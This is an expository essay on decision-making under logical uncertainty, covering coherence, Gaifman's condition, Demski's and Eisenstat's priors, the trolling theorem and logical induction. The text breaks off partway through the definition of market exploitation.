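# Decision-making under logical uncertainty over unbounded horizons without new observations

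## An agent that can think but not observe

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. A person may know exactly what π is but not whether its 87,653rd digit is odd or even, because they haven't computed it. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, has mostly set this kind of uncertainty aside. Its standard models describe an agent that learns by observing the world and has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows. The agent considered here receives no new information from outside and learns only by computing and proving. It has endless time ahead of it, but it has to act along the way, usually before it has worked out the relevant answers.

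### A coin toss and a digit of π

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss he didn't see. This uncertainty is empirical, and thinking can't resolve it because someone has to look at the coin. He may also be unsure because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π and he hasn't worked it out. That uncertainty is logical, and he can resolve it by thinking alone.

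People hold graded beliefs about mathematics all the time. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of a very large, complicated number N. Before any test divisions, a reasonable probability that N is prime is about 1/ln N, by the prime number theorem, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Whether N is prime is not random, but the estimate is still sensible for somebody who cannot run the test.

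Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts that can be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the axioms that probabilities are never negative, that a logical truth has probability 1, and that the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. So if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), since B holds in every case in which A holds. Now let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Arithmetic alone is enough to derive φ, so φ follows from any claim, including "1+1=2". Hence P(φ) is at least as high as P(1+1=2), which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ probability 0. The agent must therefore assign φ a probability of 0 or 1, even if it does not know which is right.

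Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability and give every theorem of some chosen theory probability 1. Coherence therefore assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Yuan illustrates this with a theorem that probably goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman: a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the models of the theory, the complete mathematical worlds in which its axioms hold. A theorem is true in every model, so it gets probability 1, and the agent can be unsure only about what the theory leaves open. If the theory is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, a coherent agent can doubt that these axioms are consistent, because they do not settle the question, but it must be certain of every digit of π.

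### Why a computed result is not an observation

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, fails for an agent that can only think. After learning E, the agent replaces P(A) with P(A and E)/P(E). If E is a theorem, then P(E) is 1 and P(A and E) equals P(A), so P(A) does not change. Learning from an observation works because the observation excludes some of the worlds the agent had thought possible. A correct computation excludes none of them, because the agent's program and input already fix the result, which would be the same in every world compatible with what the agent knows. This is true even though a machine has to read the answer from a register, or a person from a sheet of paper.

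An agent's beliefs can still change without new observations. In a comment on Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield describes someone who has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone and is 50% sure of it. A friend then points out that at height zero the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this test. Suppose the person had assigned probability 0.1 to the formula being wrong and passing anyway. Their new confidence is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The person already knew the area of a ring and has learned only something about their own formula. The calculation follows Bayes' rule, but its inputs violate the probability axioms, because whether the formula passes is a mathematical fact and a coherent reasoner would have given it probability 0 or 1 from the start. This kind of reasoning looks sound, but it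 is hard to find a theory that allows it.

### Good, Savage and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good ran into the difficulty early. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), he derives the rule that if H logically implies E, then the probability of E given H is 1, provided that H does not have probability 0. Yet the reasoner in his book is not quite omniscient. It holds a "body of beliefs", a stock of comparisons between probabilities, and can add what it deduces from them to the stock. The body counts as unreasonable if a contradiction turns up. The beliefs therefore grow as the reasoner makes deductions, which is similar to how much later models work. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem to this book, along with a first proposal for weakening coherence to suit reasoners with limited powers.

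In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Leonard Savage considered a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. That person can comply fully with the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. Ian Hacking replied the same year that the problem is entirely general and concerns logical consequence as much as remote digits. On his approach, as Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, the requirement P(A) ≤ P(B) applies only once somebody has proved that A implies B.

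That removes the demand for omniscience but leaves the harder half of the problem, which is what probability B should have *before* the proof. Researchers were still proposing solutions half a century later. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restate Savage's challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that one may learn from thinking or computing alone. They suggest measuring how incoherent a person's probabilities are and using that measure as a guide when the person can't achieve full coherence.

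### The setting

The agent is a program acting in a world defined by a second program or some other exact mathematical definition. It has the full text of its own program and of the world's definition. There is no randomness and no input, so everything that happens follows from these two texts. Time is an endless sequence of numbered days, and each day the agent has a finite computing budget, which may grow. A deductive process runs alongside the agent, giving it finitely many proved sentences each day and eventually including every theorem of the chosen theory. Garrabrant and colleagues call this process slow because the agent's task is to assign good probabilities to sentences well before their proofs arrive.

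Each day the agent revises its probabilities, picks one action from a finite list and earns a payoff between 0 and 1. The payoff is a mathematical fact, the output of a definite computation that the agent may not be able to finish within today's computing budget but may be able to finish within a later one.

In the running example, the agent chooses on each day t between a sure payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The example combines two cases from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023): a single choice between 0.6 and the 10^100-th binary digit, and an endless series of choices between the 2^t-th digit and a sure payment that varies from day to day. The digit's position doubles daily, reaching 1,048,576 on day 20 and passing one quintillion by day 60. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues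 know, nobody has settled whether one can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. If one cannot, an agent whose computing power grows more slowly than the digit's position learns the answers after longer and longer delays.

Suppose the digits are pseudorandom, meaning that a rule determines them but no reasoner with the agent's computing power can predict them, and suppose half of them are ones. Both assumptions seem true, but neither has been proved. Each digit is then worth 0.5 to the agent, so it is sensible to take the 0.6 every day. A logically omniscient agent would average 0.8 by taking the digit whenever it is 1 and the 0.6 on the other days. Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, gives only the second answer, which is to compute the digit and choose accordingly. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this is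 not a recommendation for a reasoner who cannot carry it out.

They argue that no theory can specify how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. They ask only that an agent that faces such choices repeatedly learn to make them well, so it need not value the digit at 0.5 on the first day. But their agent observes its reward after every choice, and the agent in the strict setting observes nothing. If that agent takes the digit on day 60, it will not know whether it has earned anything until it has done the computation.

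Logical omniscience has a second defect, which more computing power would not fix. Because the agent's program is part of the mathematics, the world can contain a reference to the agent. In what Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option gives a certain reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, picks the certain option, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what it will pick. If it will pick the certain 1/2, the other option is worth 1, so it should switch. If it will pick the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should switch back. So no deterministic, omniscient agent can choose optimally in this problem.

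### Scoring a process that never ends

An infinite sequence of payoffs has no obvious total. Three ways of scoring it recur in the literature, and they can rank the same two agents differently.

The first is the long-run average reward, which is the total payoff over the first T days divided by T, as T grows without end. If the average never settles, one can use the lowest level to which it keeps returning. Under this rule, no finite stretch of mistakes matters. An agent that takes the digit for its first thousand days and the 0.6 after that scores 0.6, the same as an agent that was right from the start.

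Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor below 1 for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the discounted total of the payoffs r₁, r₂, r₃ … is r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₃ + …, and the first 22 days carry about 90% of the total weight. An agent that takes the digit on those 22 days and learns not to on the 23rd can expect a discounted average of about 0.51 a day, against 0.6 for one that never takes it. Early errors therefore count heavily, and late learning adds almost nothing to the agent's total.

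Under the third rule, the agent receives a single final payoff that depends on the whole history. For example, it might win a prize for correctly answering one hard question on a day of its choice. More thinking can only improve the answer, but an agent that always thinks for one more day never answers, so it never receives the prize.

### What a program can settle

How well an agent can do under any of these rules depends partly on limits that no amount of computation can remove. A quantity is computable if some program can print it to any requested precision and then stop. Every digit of π is computable in this sense, so the agent in the running example lacks only time.

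A quantity is limit computable if a program can approach it by successive guesses, with no way to tell how close the current guess is. The usual example is whether a given program ever halts, known as the halting problem. One can guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while it is "no", nobody can tell whether it will change. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no single program answers every instance of it correctly, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable.

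The most important limit for logical uncertainty concerns theorems in a consistent theory strong enough to prove the outcome of every finite computation, such as Peano arithmetic. Some sentences are theorems, some are refutable (their negations are theorems), and some are neither. A program that searches for a proof or a refutation will run forever on a sentence that has neither. No program can always halt and also answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, even if it may give any answer on the rest.

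To prove this, suppose one exists and call it S. Let D be a program that runs S on the sentence "D outputs 0", then outputs 1 if S answers "yes" and 0 if S answers "no". (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text.) Since S always halts, so does D, and the theory can prove what D outputs by tracing the run. If S answers "yes", D outputs 1, so the sentence is refutable and S should have answered "no". If S answers "no", D outputs 0, so the sentence is a theorem and S should have answered "yes". S is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The Simplified Adversarial Offer uses much the same trick.

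So no program can compute coherent probabilities. Such a program would give theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0, so computing each probability to within a quarter and rounding would produce S. Coherent probabilities can still be limit computable. A program can go through all sentences in order, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it. It keeps each acceptance until it finds a refutation, then revises, and each verdict changes only finitely often. Giving the surviving sentences probability 1 and all others 0 is coherent but useless as an account of uncertainty, because it leaves nothing uncertain. An agent in this setting therefore has incoherent probabilities every day, however large its budget, and can at best approach coherence over time.

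### Five positions

There are five main positions on how such an agent should form beliefs and make choices. The first stays as close to the Bayesian picture as possible: the agent starts with a prior over ways the mathematical facts might be, and conditions on each theorem as the deductive process proves it. The second, Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction, treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit them. In the third, from Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent learns what to choose directly from reward, by testing hypotheses about what to do and following those that yield the rewards they predict. In the fourth, the agent decides before doing the mathematics what it will do for each possible result, and keeps to that policy afterwards. The fifth treats each computation as an experiment, which the agent runs to learn from the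 result, using time it could have spent on something else.

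## Conditioning a prior on proved theorems

The first position keeps Bayesian decision theory and changes only what counts as evidence. The agent starts with a prior that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, and conditions it on each proved theorem. Each day it takes the action with the highest expected payoff. In the running example, it bets on the digit if it gives more than 0.6 probability to the digit being 1, and otherwise takes the sure payment.

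Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to φ, the claim that today's digit is 1, and can prove or refute a lemma E before it chooses. It gives E probability 0.8 if φ is true and 0.4 if φ is false. If it proves E, Bayes' rule raises the probability of φ to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 2/3, and the agent should bet. If it refutes E, the probability of φ falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1/4, and the agent should take the 0.6. The agent expects 0.64 from this plan, compared with 0.6 if it ignores the lemma.

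The best argument for conditioning is that, after each result, it leads the agent to the choice it would have planned for that result beforehand. An agent that revised its beliefs differently would sometimes depart from its own best plan, so before doing the mathematics it would want to rewrite itself to follow Bayes' rule. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a blog post from May 2016 or earlier, gives this reason for using Bayesian updates on proofs. The argument does not cover problems in which the payoff after one result depends on what the agent would have done after a different result.

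All this requires a suitable prior, which is hard to find. The prior has to leave some theorems uncertain, or the agent would learn nothing from proofs. The agent has to be able to compute it, at least approximately. It should also let the agent learn about general claims from particular cases, as mathematicians do.

### Gaifman's condition

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Call the conjecture G, and let Gₙ be the claim that it holds for the first n of these numbers. Since G implies Gₙ, an agent that has checked the first n cases should give G the probability P(G)/P(Gₙ). This ratio never falls as n grows. If P(G) is above 0, the ratio approaches 1 exactly when P(Gₙ) approaches P(G).

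Gaifman's condition, which Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, requires the probability that all numbers have a given property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the numbers from 0 to n all have it. Likewise, the probability that some number has the property must equal the limit of the probability that at least one number from 0 to n has it.

Gaifman's condition looks harmless if 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in the preprint *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that it holds automatically if every model the prior allows contains only objects with names in the language. They start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any formal theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. They show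 that once the language includes arithmetic, Gaifman's condition makes the two demands incompatible.

Mercier and colleagues prove that a prior gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0 if it obeys the probability axioms, meets Gaifman's condition and gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1. The proof adds quantifiers ("for every number" and "for some number") one at a time.

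Peano arithmetic settles every claim that a finite calculation can check, so each of those claims has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Consider the claim that some number has a checkable property. If a number has it, the claim follows from that one case and gets probability 1. If no number has it, then for each n the claim that some number up to n has it gets probability 0, and by Gaifman's condition the full claim gets the limit of these probabilities, which is 0. Negation swaps 0 and 1, so the result also holds for claims that every number has such a property. The same steps then cover claims with two quantifiers, such as "for every number there is a larger prime", then three, and so on through all of arithmetic.

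An agent with such a prior would be certain and correct on the first day about whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. It would also be certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which a merely coherent agent may doubt. Consistency means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each number, but it can't prove the general claim.

The prior therefore leaves the agent no mathematical uncertainty to reason about. It is also so far from computable that no program could even approach its probabilities by successive guesses. If one could, the set of true sentences of arithmetic would be limit computable, and a formula of arithmetic would define it. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists.

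Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this problem in 1982. Their language added empirical terms to arithmetic, and they counted a prior as definable if its values on simple empirical claims were definable, because those values determine all its other values. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition covers only claims with almost no arithmetic, even though the point of adding arithmetic was to express more.

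### Demski's prior

Without Gaifman's condition, there is room for uncertainty again. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, defines a prior by imagining that someone writes a mathematical theory at random. The procedure has three parts:

1. Draw a sentence at random by choosing its symbols one after another with fixed probabilities, so that shorter sentences tend to come up more often.
2. Keep the sentence unless it contradicts those already kept, in which case discard it and draw again.
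3. Continue forever. The prior probability of φ is the chance that φ appears somewhere in the resulting sequence.

This prior is coherent. The procedure never keeps a refutable sentence, so refutable sentences have probability 0. A provable sentence can't contradict anything already kept, so the procedure keeps it when it comes up, which eventually happens with probability 1. If the procedure has kept A, and A implies B, it can never rule B out and will eventually keep it too, so B is at least as probable as A. Demski derives the rule for adding probabilities in the same way.

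No program can carry out the second step exactly, because none can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation generates many random theories and spends a limited time searching each for contradictions, raising the limit with every new theory. It outputs the share of the theories so far that contain φ. Any contradiction turns up after a finite search, so inconsistent theories make up a shrinking fraction of the sample and the share approaches P(φ). The prior is therefore limit computable.

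The procedure can also start from a chosen list of axioms, but it has trouble *learning* a theory that needs infinitely many, such as Peano arithmetic. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a modified version that draws programs at random, each of which may print infinitely many sentences. A single short program can print all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so the theory as a whole gets a positive probability.

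Demski suggests that the approximations behave somewhat like a mathematician with limited time. If a general claim is provable but its proof is too long to find, its estimated probability should still tend to rise as the agent finds more true instances. He acknowledges that he can't make this precise without further assumptions, and that no number of instances need push the probability to 1, because the prior allows worlds in which every named instance holds but the general claim fails. Demski finds this undesirable in some cases. By the theorem of Mercier and colleagues, though, a coherent prior over arithmetic could avoid it in every case only by assigning probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic.

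### Why no coherent prior is computable

Mercier and colleagues also study coherent priors over arithmetic that need not satisfy Gaifman's condition. They first show that some of these priors are limit computable, using a procedure that accepts every sentence it can't refute. Since a single run leaves nothing uncertain, they combine several. One run might start from the axioms plus an empirical claim and another from the axioms plus its negation, each with weight 1/2. An agent that observes whether the claim is true can condition on the result and discard one run. But every theorem has probability 1 in every run, so conditioning on a theorem changes nothing.

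Their second result is that no coherent prior over arithmetic is computable. The argument about the separating program S already implies this, but Mercier and colleagues prove it differently. If a program could compute such a prior to any precision, it could go through a list of all sentences and, for each one, add either the sentence or its negation to a growing collection, always keeping the probability of the whole collection above 0. At least one of the two choices must work, since their probabilities add up to that of the collection so far. To find one that works, the program would compute both probabilities with increasing precision until one is clearly above 0.

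The finished collection contains each sentence or its negation. It is consistent, since a contradiction has probability 0, and it contains every theorem, since the negation of a theorem also has probability 0. So the program would have produced a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies no program can do.

Mercier and colleagues also rule out a program that only approaches each probability from below, which would be less useful but would still support statements such as "the probability is at least 0.3". The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so lower bounds for the negation give upper bounds for the sentence. Together, the upper and lower bounds would make the probability computable.

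Giving a machine random input doesn't guarantee a coherent assignment either. *The Two Update Problem Part 2* points out that if it did, one could feed the machine an endless string of 1s and compute a completion of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible. It also considers machines with an oracle for the halting problem, which could produce coherent assignments, but no ordinary program could approximate the resulting prior.

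Only limit computable priors are left, and Mercier and colleagues doubt that they are any use to a finite reasoner, for whom falling just short of computability is as bad as falling far short. A further problem for the Bayesian is that an agent approximating a coherent prior changes its estimates by searching longer for contradictions. It does not use Bayes' rule to make these changes, so the argument from earlier plans does not support them.

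An agent that learns from proofs by conditioning therefore needs a weaker kind of coherence. Propositional coherence requires probabilities to respect only the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and treats sentences that contain none of these words as unanalysed blocks. The sentence "91 is prime or 91 is not prime" must have probability 1, but "91 is prime" may have probability 0.4, even though 91 is 7 × 13. A program can check propositional coherence with truth tables and compute priors that satisfy it. Many theorems then start with a probability below 1, so conditioning on them changes the agent's beliefs.

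### The trolling theorem

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that someone can mislead such an agent by showing it only correct proofs, pushing its probability for an unsettled claim φ as low or as high as they like. The post calls this trolling and credits the version below mainly to Scott Garrabrant. This version assumes that the prior is computable and propositionally coherent, and that it gives no theorem probability 0, since an agent can't condition on something it has ruled out. φ can be any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

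The first step is to show that there is always a theorem ψ with P(ψ given φ) at most 1/2. Suppose there were none. Every theorem would then have a probability above 1/2 given φ, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. For simplicity, assume that the program prints each probability exactly, as a fraction. A second program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by computing P(ψ given φ) and answering "yes" if it is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This second program would always halt, but no program that always halts can separate theorems from refutable sentences.

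The agent then sees a proof of "φ implies ψ", which is a theorem because ψ is one. "φ implies ψ" is false only if φ is true and ψ is false, so conditioning on it removes that case and leaves the relative probabilities of the other cases unchanged. This multiplies the odds of φ, P(φ)/P(not-φ), by P(ψ given φ), which is at most 1/2.

Suppose φ starts with probability 1/2 and P(ψ given φ) is exactly 1/2. The agent then gives 1/4 to "φ and ψ", 1/4 to "φ and not-ψ", and 1/2 to not-φ. The proof rules out "φ and not-ψ", so the probability of φ falls to (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. The agent's new probabilities still meet the conditions of the theorem, so a suitable new ψ exists and the step can be repeated. Further theorems of this kind lower the probability of φ to 1/5, then 1/9, then 1/17. Ten in total bring the odds of φ from even to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.001.

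Theorems of the form "not-φ implies ψ" work in the opposite direction, at least doubling the odds of φ each time. Twenty of them would take φ from odds of 1 to 1,024 up to at least 1,024 to 1. A program can find them by listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic and computing the agent's conditional probability for each until one is low enough. If φ is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, the odds can swing back and forth forever. If it is decidable, the swings end when φ is proved or refuted, but until then the agent can be confidently wrong any number of times.

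In the running example, a single theorem can change the agent's choice. Let φ be the statement that today's digit is 1. The agent gives φ probability 1/2, so it plans to take the sure payment of 0.6. If ψ has probability 1/2 given not-φ, conditioning on the theorem "not-φ implies ψ" raises the probability of φ to 2/3, and the agent takes the bet instead. If the digits are pseudorandom and half of them are ones, the bet is still worth 0.5 on average, so an agent misled this way every day loses an average of 0.1 a day.

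The agent's response is partly reasonable. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice to show that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* notes that learning of this strange consequence may make someone doubt the axiom. In the trolling case, however, the strange consequence ψ is itself a theorem, and the agent finds it surprising only because it hasn't proved it yet. Suppose φ has probability 1/2, and ψ has probability 1/2 given either φ or not-φ. If the agent learned ψ, the probability of φ would stay at 1/2. The probability falls to 1/3 because the agent has learned only the weaker sentence "φ implies ψ". If it also learned "not-φ implies ψ", which is also true, the probability of φ would return to 1/2.

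An isolated agent has no adversary, but its beliefs still depend partly on which questions it happens to work on first. The main worry in the post is that mathematicians of this kind may be "trolling themselves". Conditioning on a theorem of the form "φ implies ψ" multiplies the odds of φ by P(ψ given φ), which is at most 1. So an agent that spends a month deriving consequences of φ, perhaps hoping to find a contradiction, will become steadily less confident in φ even if it finds none. If it had spent the month on the consequences of not-φ, it would have become more confident in φ.

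The deductive process in this setting eventually proves every theorem, but it can still go through misleading stretches. These can keep recurring because there are infinitely many theorems and the agent faces a new decision every day. The lemma behind the trolling theorem applies again after every update, so there is always another theorem to which the agent assigns a probability of at most 1/2.

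The same post examines whether it helps to condition on a sentence being provable, instead of on the sentence itself, when agents also accept that whatever is provable is true. The trick still works, though the conditions on which claims are vulnerable change slightly. The post leaves open whether some prior could resist every ordering that is no harder to compute than the prior itself, so that misleading an agent would take more computing power than the agent has. It describes such a result as unlikely.

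The post also suggests that an agent might resist trolling if it modelled how someone chose the theorems it sees. Similarly, a person who sees only red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether a friend is picking at random or picking out red ones. The post did not yet include a method for building this into a prior.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a way, described in the January 2018 post *An Untrollable Mathematician*. His prior starts like Demski's. A fixed probability distribution μ gives every sentence a positive weight, and a random procedure draws sentences from μ one at a time, discarding any that contradict those already kept. But Eisenstat requires only propositional consistency, which a program can check, so the agent can compute its probabilities to any desired accuracy in finite time.

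He also reinterprets the sequence so that its n-th sentence is the n-th theorem the agent will learn. When the deductive process produces its n-th theorem S, the agent conditions on the fact that the n-th announced sentence is S, which includes when S came up as well as S itself. The trolling theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent conditions on S alone.

The probability of φ after some announcements is the chance that the random procedure, continuing from where they stop, keeps φ rather than not-φ. If the announcements don't settle φ by propositional logic, φ could be the next sentence drawn, and the chance of this is at least μ(φ). The same holds for not-φ. So until φ is settled, its probability stays between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(not-φ), whatever the agent has learned and in whatever order. For example, if both weights are 0.01, no list of theorems can push the probability of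 φ below 0.01 or above 0.99 without settling it.

The probability of φ also converges, even if no proof or refutation is ever found. A comment on the post gives a short version of the argument, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose μ(φ) is 0.001. The weights add up to 1, so some finite set of sentences that includes φ has a total weight above 0.99999, leaving less than 0.00001 for everything outside it. At each draw, the procedure is therefore at least 100 times as likely to pick φ as to pick a sentence from outside the set. So with a probability of at least 99%, it settles φ before it draws anything from outside the set.

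The sentences in the finite set can be assigned true and false in only finitely many ways. Each announcement may rule out some of these assignments, but after some day no more are ruled out, because those that remain are compatible with everything the agent will ever learn. After that day, new theorems can affect φ's probability only through sentences outside the set, and they change it by at most about one percentage point. A larger finite set makes this remaining effect as small as one likes.

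This also explains why the order of the theorems doesn't affect the limit. The limit depends on which assignments the announcements eventually rule out, which depends only on which sentences the agent eventually learns. A misleading order can still delay convergence. If the deductive process eventually announces every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is coherent for the whole theory. The limit is not computable, as the theorem of Mercier and colleagues requires, although each day's probabilities are.

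The bounds are much weaker for long sentences. Only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any fixed positive level, such as 0.01, so for nearly all sentences the permitted range is almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. If μ gives a sentence of length ℓ bits a weight of roughly 2^−ℓ, the probability of a claim that takes 100 bits to write may fall to about 10^−30.

Smaller changes in probability can also lead to a bad decision. Let φ be a long claim about today's digit, and let ψ be a much shorter theorem that the deductive process has not yet proved. Assume that a sentence and its negation have equal weight, so φ and ψ both start at about 1/2. Suppose the agent then learns "not-φ implies ψ". The random procedure will probably draw ψ or not-ψ long before it draws φ or not-φ. Half the time it draws not-ψ, which forces φ to be true, and otherwise φ stays at about 1/2. The probability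 of φ therefore rises to about 3/4, and the agent wrongly takes the bet instead of the 0.6.

The proof of convergence concerns a single sentence over many days. But in the running example, the agent faces a new sentence every day and has to act on it that same day, perhaps long before the sentence's probability has settled. To do well, it needs to apply what it has learned from earlier digits to the next one.

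### Patterns among unproved claims

Eisenstat's prior is poor at extrapolating from proved digits to unproved ones, because propositional logic does not connect claims about different digits. Suppose a sentence and its negation have equal weight, and the deductive process has proved that 900 of the first 1,000 binary digits in some series are ones. The probability that the next digit is 1 stays at about 1/2. That value is sensible for the binary digits of π, but the agent assigns it by default and would assign the same value for a series in which nearly every digit is 1.

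A similar weakness in Demski's prior had come up at a workshop in December 2013. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, lists four properties that the participants wanted from a prior:

- The agent can compute it, and can quickly approximate the effect of a new axiom.
- As the agent considers more sentences, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which it added them.
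- A sentence of length ℓ has a probability of at least 2^−ℓ unless logic rules it out.
- If the agent learns that 90% of a long list of claims are true, it gives each of them a probability of about 0.9, unless logic demands otherwise.

Demski's prior has the second and third properties. It is computable if the agent considers only finitely many sentences, though probably not quickly. It lacks the fourth property, an objection that Hahn credits to Paul Christiano.

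If an agent learns that exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated claims are true, Demski's procedure settles the claims one at a time, in effect by tossing a fair coin for each. After about 2 × 10^99 tosses it has used up all 10^99 of the permitted false claims, and it must make the remaining 8 × 10^99 true. The overall share of true claims is correct, but claims with short descriptions get a probability of about 0.5 because the procedure tends to reach them first, while it is still tossing coins. Hahn points out that this includes claims about enormous numbers that have a short formula.

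Even if the agent knew that 90% of the digits on offer were ones, Demski's prior would still assign a probability of about 0.5 to the digit being a one on a day with a short description. The agent would therefore take the 0.6 and pass up a bet worth 0.9. It would make this mistake on the early, easily described days that count most under discounting. The workshop produced several ideas for repairing the prior, including one that changes the statistical claim to give short sentences more weight, but Hahn describes none of them as complete.

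Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tries to add learning to Eisenstat's prior. In the original prior, propositional consistency is the only constraint on the sequence of theorems. Appel also lets the random procedure draw programs as possible further constraints. Each program reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. For example, a program might encode trust in a particular calculator by rejecting any list that contradicts its output.

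A program enters the pool only if it accepts every sentence announced so far. When the procedure draws a new sentence φ, some programs in the pool may accept only φ and others only not-φ. The procedure then chooses between φ and not-φ at random, in proportion to the total weight of the programs on each side, and removes the programs that reject its choice. As the agent conditions on theorems, programs that reject any of them are removed, while constraints that the theorems satisfy remain. Appel expects the agent to eventually trust every such constraint that is quick enough to check.

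Appel calls this part of the argument "handwaving", and an update to the post reports a gap in it. A constraint can accept every list up to some point and then reject both φ and not-φ, and the procedure has to drop it to continue. As a result, the agent may become nearly certain that a rule that has held so far will eventually fail, even if it is a true rule of logic. The method also seems to suit strict rules better than statistical ones. A program that always predicts a 1 drops out at the first 0, so it is hard to see how the agent would reach a probability of 0.9.

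Suppose an agent with a computable prior of this kind takes every announced sentence to be true. It can then never give a probability above 1/2 to the hypothesis that the deductive process will announce all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, even though the hypothesis is correct and the agent has the full text of the process. If it did, it would also have to give every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence one below 1/2. Computing these probabilities would again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do.

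The result covers only agents that treat the hypothesis as implying all its consequences at once, as Bayesian probability requires. Garrabrant and colleagues drop that requirement in logical induction, where beliefs are market prices that need not change according to Bayes' rule.

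## Logical induction and prices no efficient trader can exploit

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the probability axioms by arguing that if someone bets at odds that violate them, a bookmaker can sell him a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book is too much to ask of a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking. If he gives a theorem probability 0.5, any bookmaker who knows the proof can take his money without risk, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this objection in 1990 and, like Hacking before him, called for a weaker standard.

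Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by limiting the bookmaker. They say a reasoner handles mathematics well if no efficient bookmaker who risks a limited amount can win unlimited money from it, even over endless time. They don't require coherence on any particular day, though it follows in the limit. They list 17 properties that people have wanted from a mathematical reasoner. They designed their algorithm for only two, that a program can run it and that efficient bookmakers can't exploit it, and they prove that ten of the others follow.

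### Prices, traders and plausible worlds

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. The list for day n gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. A price of 0.75 therefore means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75% that day and will buy or sell shares in φ at that price.

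A trader is a rule that produces a set of orders for each day. The number of shares it buys or sells may depend on all the prices so far, including today's, but must vary continuously with them. A trader is efficiently computable if it can produce its orders for day n within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n³. That is enough time to find patterns and write down sentences, but often not enough to work out whether the sentences are true.

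To judge a trader's performance, Garrabrant and colleagues need to value shares in sentences not yet proved or disproved. They do this using worlds, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys propositional logic and labels true every sentence the deductive process has proved by then. Until the deductive process proves that 1 + 1 = 2, some plausible worlds label that sentence false. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash balance, plus 1 for each share it owns in a sentence that is true there, minus 1 for each such share it has sold without owning.

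A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed level in any plausible world but has no upper limit. In symbols, let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of all the trades up to day n. The trader exploits the market if the set

{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n}

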